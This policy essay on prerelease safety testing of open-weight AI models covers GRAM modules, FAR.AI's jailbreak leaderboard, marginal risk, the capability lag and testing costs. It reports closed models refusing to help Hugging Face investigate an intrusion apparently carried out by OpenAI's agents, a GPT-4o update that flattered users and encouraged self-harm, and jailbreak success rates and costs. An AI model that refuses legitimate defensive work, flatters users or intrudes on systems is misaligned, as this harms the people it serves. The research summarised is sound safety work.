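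Hacking depends on much more common skills. To break into a program, a model has to read the code, notice a mistake, work out what an unexpected input would do, and write a few lines to test it. A programmer fixing the same mistake follows nearly the same steps. A developer could filter guides to attack tools out of the training data, but it could not filter out programming without ruining the model for people who want help with code. An agent that can run programs may also rediscover a missing technique by trial and error. Casper and colleagues include hacking among the skills for which they do not know whether filtering can separate the harmful from the useful.

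### Keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to sell them a full model and publish a filtered one would have to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to get both from a single training run. Most of the team work at the American company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

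A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that does much of its processing. GRAM adds several small blocks, or modules, beside the large one, each reserved for a hazardous field. With two modules, a layer computes:

output = core(input) + *a* × virology(input) + *b* × cyber(input)

Here *a* and *b* are 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. During training, the label on each piece of text determines which weights change. Ordinary text changes the core. Virology text always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment it changed the rest of the model only about half the time, so most of what was specific to virology collected in the module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

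Roland and colleagues score the result by comparing the GRAM model with an ordinary model trained on all the text. If the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training when it first matched the GRAM model at predicting virology papers, the GRAM model scores 0.60. Perfect removal would score 0, and no removal would score 1.

The GRAM paper trained models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. GRAM removed each field and kept the other abilities about as well as filtering the training data did, using a fifth of the computing power needed for five separately filtered models. When only half the text had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed fields and filtering scored 0.85, where a lower score means more complete removal. Filtering did worse because it let the unlabelled virology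 papers through. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more complete as size increased.

These results are promising but fall short of what an open-weight release would need. A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant, although in small models much of that score reflects general language ability. The hostile retraining used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover part of what they removed. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They also did not apply the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training could weaken the separation.

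GRAM does not solve the problem with hacking either. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but this does not show that deleting it from a capable model would leave that model unable to hack. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful skill may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Amodei, whose company contributed to the research, cites GRAM as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

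### Where a common pass mark would become a ban

For biology, requiring open and closed models to meet the same safety standard need not amount to a ban on open models. A developer could filter its training data or delete a module, then publish a model that is excellent at most things but poor at virology, even after testers retrain it and give it the relevant papers. The evidence comes from small models, but open developers could try these methods.

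Neither filtering nor modules have yet been shown to remove a model's hacking ability while preserving its programming ability. A fixed limit on hacking ability would therefore also limit how good an open-weight model could be at programming, and only closed developers could sell models above that level. The regulator could raise the limit as downloadable models improve, but it would then be judging marginal risk, and the safeguards would have little effect on its decision.

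Some people expect that capable open-weight models can pass safety testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American laboratories regularly publish open-weight models, each after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for legal permission to cooperate on security. The think tank argues that a model can be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish, but admits that the range of models that meet both conditions may be narrow. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, think it is far too early to dismiss built-in safeguards. They would set stricter conditions for more capable models and might eventually give some weights only to verified users.

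A developer would need to know the pass mark early, because it has to filter the data or build in the modules before the main training run. If a test in the final week before release revealed a problem, the developer would have to pay for another training run, withhold the weights or sell access.

Built-in safeguards also do little good if an attacker can download an equally capable model without them. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority. Safer American models would give honest users a better choice, but they would not stop a criminal from choosing a different model.

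### How closed safeguards fail

That criminal can also choose among closed models, and some are easy to jailbreak. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies AI security, compared the safeguards of four closed models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They tested these attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of those five fields.

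| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, the cost on Grok fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The zeros also need careful interpretation, because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that testers eventually broke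 every system they tried.

The results undercut any rule that would treat a model as safe because its weights are private. Getting past Grok's refusals cost $58, which made them not much more of an obstacle than those of a model that someone else has already "abliterated" (modified to remove its refusals) and posted online. The company might still notice the attacker and ban the account, but that protects the public only if the company is monitoring how its model is used.

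Defenders of closed models reply that the company can repair the failure. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Davies reports that the time testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. A company can also restore an older version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

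The ability to repair closed models after release is an advantage, but companies do not always use it well. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A regulator that gives closed models credit for being repairable would therefore have to retest them after release to check that the repairs had worked.

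Testing safeguards requires a standard to judge them against. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard, but says a model can meet it and still be insecure.

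## How much risk an open release adds

A criminal who can already download one capable model gains little from a second model like it. Many defenders of open release therefore want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between two estimates:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes. If there is already a 10% chance this year of a cyberattack costing $1 billion, and publishing a model would raise it to 12%, expected harm rises from $100 million to $120 million. That $20 million increase is the marginal risk of the release. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. Before the release, the regulator has to estimate expected harm both with and without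 it, but afterwards it can observe only what happens with the model released.

### Estimating the difference

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for making the estimate. The group had 25 members, including staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. An assessor should:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
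2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. List the defences that exist already, such as spam filters, software updates and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond what steps 2 and 3 account for.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not whether a web search gives the same information.

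They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other automatic tools for years and defenders could run the same searches on their own software and fix what they found. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce than photo-editing software had, and the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone and could not plausibly be withdrawn.

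The first of those judgements is now out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Anyone applying the same six steps today would have to reconsider at least the fourth and fifth.

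### The case for lighter testing

Small developers have a good argument for lighter testing based on marginal risk. Suppose a university wants to publish a model that scores far below several models anyone can already download. A criminal would choose one of the better models, so the university's release would add almost no risk. The university could show this with a few cheap benchmarks and skip the expensive retraining that OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

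The argument is sound but incomplete, because a model with a low general score can still score high in a dangerous field. A small model trained mainly on biology papers could be poor at law and programming and still be the best downloadable model for virology. The cheap benchmarks therefore have to test each dangerous field separately.

Price also affects the risk. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro got less far into the network, and repeated attempts don't help if a model can never complete a necessary step. But if a weaker model occasionally succeeds, a low price can make up for many failures.

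Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### How small increases add up

A regulator who looks only at marginal risk can approve a series of releases that each look harmless but together add a lot of risk. In this example, with invented numbers, the regulator allows any release that adds no more than $10 million to expected yearly harm. Five developers publish models, each slightly more capable than the last.

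| Release | Expected yearly harm before | Expected yearly harm after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $108 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Second | $108 million | $117 million | $9 million | $17 million |
| Third | $117 million | $125 million | $8 million | $25 million |
| Fourth | $125 million | $134 million | $9 million | $34 million |
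| Fifth | $134 million | $143 million | $9 million | $43 million |

All five models pass, and expected harm rises by 43%. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model added less than $10 million, because each measures from the previous release. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and something like it can already happen. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, and once gpt-oss was out, the next developer could add it to the models it compares its own against.

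The regulator could instead measure every release against the original $100 million. The second model would then fail, because the total would have risen by $17 million. But its developer could fairly object that another developer's model added $8 million of that, so blocking the second release would prevent only $9 million. A limit on the total would be fairer if the regulator announced it in advance and revised it as defences improved. No developer could enforce such a limit alone, because none controls what the others publish.

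The reasoning also fails when two developers are about to publish similar models. Each can argue that its own release adds no risk because the other model will be available anyway. If both act on that argument, they will both publish without counting the harm.

Real increases may be less smooth than those in the table, because the harm can jump when a model first becomes able to finish an attack. An intruder who gets only halfway into a company's network may do little damage. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, but in the institutes' earlier tests only closed models had completed the whole attack.

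### Closed models as a baseline

If a closed model's safeguards stop anyone from misusing it, publishing an equally capable open-weight model adds risk. Developers of open-weight models sometimes overlook this when they argue that a release adds no risk because the public can already use a closed model of equal ability.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask an AI model for help with a serious cyberattack. A closed model's refusals, filters and account bans stop 950 of them, so 50 get help. An open-weight model with the same skills, and with its refusals removed, could help all 1,000. A capability test would show no difference between the two models, but releasing the open-weight model would give 950 more people help with an attack.

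The real difference would be smaller, because some of the 1,000 could not run a very large model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because using these models takes so much computing power and expertise. But they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. The difference would also be smaller if the closed model had weak safeguards. FAR.AI, for example, found a way past Grok's refusals that cost $58, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming, without checking, that closed models are safer.

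SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, made this kind of comparison in 2026. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the model most dangerous to the public may be a slightly weaker one that helps anybody who asks.

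CAISI's results qualify the finding about refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 therefore has safeguards, but they depend mainly on how a request is worded. An attacker could avoid them by leaving out the motive, or remove them from a downloaded copy.

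Papadatos's claim is sound, but it isn't enough to judge how great the risk from GLM-5.2 is. A model that refuses nothing adds little harm if it isn't very capable or if attackers already have something as good. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so attackers probably could not download anything better in June 2026.

### Measuring the capability lag

The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To calculate it, researchers find the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and measure the time between the two releases.

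For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the hardest eight needed ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

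The lag was longer on the 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

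AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and because a model may stall either when it cannot hack the next machine or when it loses track of a long plan. The study covers only two open-weight models and tests only hacking. Its results also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI tested those two in April 2026, they showed some of the largest advances in hacking it had recorded.

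In the joint assessment later in July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. When closed models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable.

Other researchers have measured the lag across many skills. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and publishes a separate index for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses the hacking index to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

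| Source | What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2025 estimate | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | Leading models, on average | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
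| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

These figures vary partly because the lag changes between releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. An average over a period therefore measures something different from a figure for release day. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

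The choice of tests matters at least as much. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched the leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI tested the harder work of turning a flaw into an attack and found it well behind those models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from outside hosting companies that run open-weight models badly.

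The lag shows no clear trend. AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink between 2025 and mid-2026. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag in general ability widened slightly over a similar period. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend line on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

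The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones. The United States had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to train new models on their models' answers. A testing rule that assumed a fixed or steadily shrinking lag could be wrong within months.

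### What the lag is good for

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities and no safeguards.

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, makes a broader argument from open-weight models' lag behind closed ones, which he estimates at about six months and expects to last. He argues that if closed developers learn to make their models reliably safe while open-weight models remain dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. His argument concerns the danger that AI systems escape human control, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe.

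With criminals, Alexander expects small disasters to come before large ones, and governments to respond to the small ones. If hackers use open-weight models to cause billions of dollars of damage, he thinks politicians will restrict the models long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects a similar sequence, because most past attempts killed nobody and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He therefore opposes spending political effort on a ban now.

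The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that the first warning could be a catastrophe. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period when AI makes it only slightly worse. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, so a small one would come first.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it riskier to wait for a first disaster before acting, because a ban would not remove the copies people had already saved, and a dangerous model could go on causing harm long afterward.

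Preparation time also has to be long enough for the slowest defenders. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's data and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. Six months may be plenty for a browser company that updates its users' software automatically, while a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may have changed nothing by then. Testing before release could make that time more useful, since defenders could learn from a published score which skills they would soon face.

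### Attack and defence

Defenders can download open-weight models too. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, when closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Claude Opus and Fable were among the models that refused to help reverse-engineer the intruders' methods, according to CBS News. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2, the model SaferAI criticised for refusing nothing.

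The incident is good evidence that refusals can harm defenders. Investigating an attack and preparing one often require the same steps, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some investigators. A closed developer could give verified security teams a less restricted model, but those teams would then depend on the developer's permission during an emergency, and the agents that intruded on Hugging Face belonged to one such developer.

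The signatories of the July industry letter draw a general lesson about arming defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos considers this overstated, because attackers adapt faster. Both could be right about different targets. One fix to a widely used program can protect every customer who installs it, which supports Delangue, but attackers can still exploit the flaw against customers who haven't installed the fix.

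One investigation also can't establish how the benefits compare with the harms across all users. Hugging Face had skilled staff and powerful computers, and many victims of hacking have neither. Its experience doesn't show how defenders with an open-weight model compare with defenders who have access to a closed one without the obstructive filters, which is the comparison that would be useful to a regulator.

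Amodei argues that attackers have the advantage in biology. One reason to think so is that a software company can write and distribute a fix within days, whereas a vaccine must be developed, trialled and manufactured before millions of people can receive it. He also rejects the claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

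The main reply is that biological weapons are hard to make even with good instructions. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, published in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, reports the argument that the practical barriers to making them are far higher than those to attacking software. An attacker needs equipment, materials and the manual skill to keep cells alive and avoid contamination. A language model supplies none of these directly, though it may help someone learn the skill.

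In a randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a reduction to more than a doubling.

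The trial is stronger evidence than a written test because participants did hands-on work. It supports the view that reading good answers is not enough to make a beginner a virologist. But so few participants in either group finished that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help.

A greater limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to ten months in biology, as they have in other fields, people could download equally capable ones by spring 2026. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about the open-weight models of early 2026. Finding out how much a beginner would gain from Kimi K3.1 Pro would take another trial with current models. Until someone runs one, regulators have more reason for caution in biology than in hacking,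 where the harm from a mistake is usually easier to repair.

### Testing by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues turn marginal risk into a rule for how much testing a release needs. Their framework, published in November 2026 by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, compares an open-weight model with the best closed ones and sets three levels:

| Position of the open-weight model | What the developer should do |
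|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive prerelease tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests, with the industry and users largely governing themselves |

This approach would spare most small developers the cost of full testing. Like RAND's proportional evaluation, it also reflects the need for separate tests for open weights. But when closed models improve, an open-weight model can drop from the middle level to the lowest without becoming any less capable. If closed developers held back new models for a few months, the same open-weight model could need heavier testing without having become more dangerous.

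UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 significantly below the leading closed models, which suggests the lowest level, but they also concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself when directed to and given initial access. The fact that a closed model could attack such a network more reliably doesn't make the company any safer from Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues give no figure for how far below the frontier "well below" is, so a developer could argue for the lighter tests. Z.ai has an interest here because its own models have trailed the closed frontier.

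In August 2026 Z.ai decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further safety work because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners it had vetted tested the model first. By Barry's measure GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, so a rule based only on distance from the frontier would have required less caution.

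Other parts of the framework would correct some of these faults. Tse and colleagues set "red lines", outcomes such as serious biological or cyber harm that no release may make possible, and these stay fixed as frontier models improve. They want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because developers cannot control who uses them. They would also have developers periodically review whether a series of small increases in risk has added up to a large one.

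The framework would also let the limit depend on how well society can withstand an attack, so that better cybersecurity or checks on synthetic DNA orders could justify releasing a more capable model. That makes sense for a service a company sells in one country, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, and the framework does not specify whose resilience should count.

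A regulator could keep the lighter tests for small developers without basing them on how far a model is behind the frontier. It could give every model a short capability test in each dangerous field, with refusals removed, and excuse a model from full testing only if it scored below a fixed threshold. For hacking, the threshold might be 5 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. The regulator could raise the threshold when defences improved, or lower it if weaker models turned out to cause harm, but a rival's new release would not change how much testing a model needed.

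## What testing costs open developers in money and time

A short hacking benchmark can cost less than two dollars to run on an open-weight model, while a test that retrains a large model, as a well-funded attacker would, can cost more than a million. The burden on open developers therefore depends mostly on which tests a rule requires and how long developers must wait for the results.

### The parts of the bill

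*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the computing cost of running several ready-made benchmarks at April 2025 prices. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, cost $1.57 to run on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and $197 on GPT-4.5, a closed OpenAI model that was unusually expensive to use.

Tests that keep an agent working for a long time cost more. Testing nine models for *AutoformBench* (2026), which measures how well models translate advanced mathematics into a form a computer can check, cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Unsuccessful runs made up 45% of runs but 62% of the spending. Tests of dangerous skills are also most useful near the limit of what a model can do, where many attempts will fail.

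Good safeguards are expensive to test for a similar reason. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of a random search for jailbreaks at more than $14,200 for the two models that FAR.AI never broke.

Petri is a tool for automated behaviour tests in which one AI model puts the tested model through invented situations and another judges how it behaved. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a simple audit costs $0.80 to $1.50, and one that uses more computing to make the situation realistic costs $19 to $34. The total cost depends more on the number of audits than on the price of each, and one set of results in the paper cost about $160,000.

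Worst-case fine-tuning is much more expensive. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, they assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time alone. That figure is the hypothetical attacker's budget, not OpenAI's actual cost, but a tester who wants to match such an attacker needs a similar sum.

Much of the remaining cost is people's time. Specialists have to write questions, build simulated networks and interpret the results. The biology data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues reused in *Deep Ignorance* had cost more than $200,000 to make. Human trials also need participants. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had 153 beginners, would cost a developer $765,000 before paying any researchers, assuming $5,000 per participant for pay, laboratory space and supplies.

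Germany's Federal Statistical Office calculated in 2024 that compliance for a "high-risk" system would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. High-risk is the European Union's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, so the estimate does not describe a frontier model and is only loosely comparable. On compliance costs, the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models says only that work on the gravest risks deserves significant time and resources.

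### A $2 million test and two training budgets

The table adds up the costs of one serious prerelease test. The prices of benchmarks, audits and retraining are based on the published figures above, and everything else is an assumption. The red team is a group of experts hired to attack the model.

| Part of the test | Assumed cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and automated audits | $100,000 | Five long benchmarks at $14,000 each and 1,000 realistic audits at $30 each |
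| Worst-case fine-tuning | $1,000,000 | The bottom of the attacker's seven-figure budget |
| Specialist staff | $500,000 | Five people for four months, at $300,000 a year each |
| Expert red team | $200,000 | Ten experts for 20 days, at $1,000 a day each |
| Outside evaluators | $200,000 | Four people for ten weeks, at $5,000 a week each |
| Total | $2,000,000 | Without a human trial |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, a fairly small training budget, and the test would add 48% to it. The same test would add less than 0.7% to the cost of a leading model that took $300 million to develop.

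Smaller models are cheaper to retrain, but staff costs would stay the same. Training gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less chip time, worth a little over $420,000. If retraining also cost a tenth as much, the total bill would fall only to $1.1 million, still about two and a half times the cost of training.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) is more reassuring. The think tank, which was arguing for stricter rules, estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations. The large developer's 0.7% falls within that range, but the 48% is far above it, even though gpt-oss-120b probably used enough computing to be among the models the estimate covers.

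Part of the difference is that the $4.2 million covers only chip time, whereas total investment also includes salaries, data and failed experiments. If those brought the total to $20 million, the test would add 10%, or 5% without the worst-case fine-tuning. A small developer could therefore afford to meet a rule that requires documents and benchmarks much more easily than one that requires worst-case fine-tuning, which is also the test that open weights make most necessary.

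### What a month's wait is worth

Delay hurts developers because new models soon overtake old ones. An open-weight model might trail the best closed models by 120 days if released without a review, close to the four-month estimates from Epoch AI and AISI. A 30-day government review would increase the gap to 150 days if closed developers kept releasing models as usual. If customers would have found the model attractive for only four months, the review would use up a quarter of that time.

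A model's time as the best one available for download can be even shorter. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 got considerably further than GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated attack. A 30-day review would have delayed GLM-5.2's release to 16 July, leaving it about 11 days before K3's weights were due instead of about 41.

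These losses occur only if rivals don't have to wait too. If closed developers and Moonshot had also waited 30 days, every release would have come a month later, and neither the lag nor GLM-5.2's time in the lead would have changed. Each company would still have had to wait an extra month for its revenue, which could be serious for a start-up short of cash. In the United States, the calculation is hypothetical for Chinese open-weight models, because officials said in August 2026 that these would not face government testing, The Straits Times reported.

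Developers can also continue other work during testing. Wallace and colleagues ran their tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online up to 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, so a 30-day review starting at the online launch would have delayed the weights by only 19 days.

### Delays so far

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss a few days before its planned release in July 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and another look at "high-risk areas", and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it later as it does closed models. The company published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late.

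Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI was testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran some of the biology tests, finished its analysis before Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison left out both. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba then published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI apparently spent time on safety that its rivals did not. But the delay did not ruin the release, since gpt-oss-120b was later downloaded millions of times a month.

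The clearest example of a delay for safety work in 2026 is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back for two weeks in August. Another company also delayed a release voluntarily, and both delays lasted less than 30 days. They are a poor guide to how long a government review would take, because a developer that delays its own model has a commercial reason to finish quickly.

### Does precaution keep open models behind?

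Some critics worry more about models that developers never publish than about the cost of testing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that American companies were settling into publishing weights only for models behind the frontier. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models in future.

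According to the essay, vague rules push open developers further in this direction. A closed developer that is unsure what counts as reasonable care can release a model, watch how people use it, and correct mistakes. An open developer may be held responsible for what strangers do with copies it cannot recall, so its safest choice is to publish a weaker model or none. The essay warns that businesses and public agencies would then have to rent capable AI from a few companies, and it argues for restrictions only where the evidence of serious risk meets a minimum level of confidence.

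The essay is right that uncertainty affects open developers more, but testing is only one cause of that uncertainty, and clear tests could reduce it. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss whether or not a law required testing, but with a published pass mark it would at least have known what evidence was enough. The essay calls a duty to obtain outside evaluations before release "relatively straightforward" and sees few good objections to it. It argues mainly against licensing, bans and open-ended liability.

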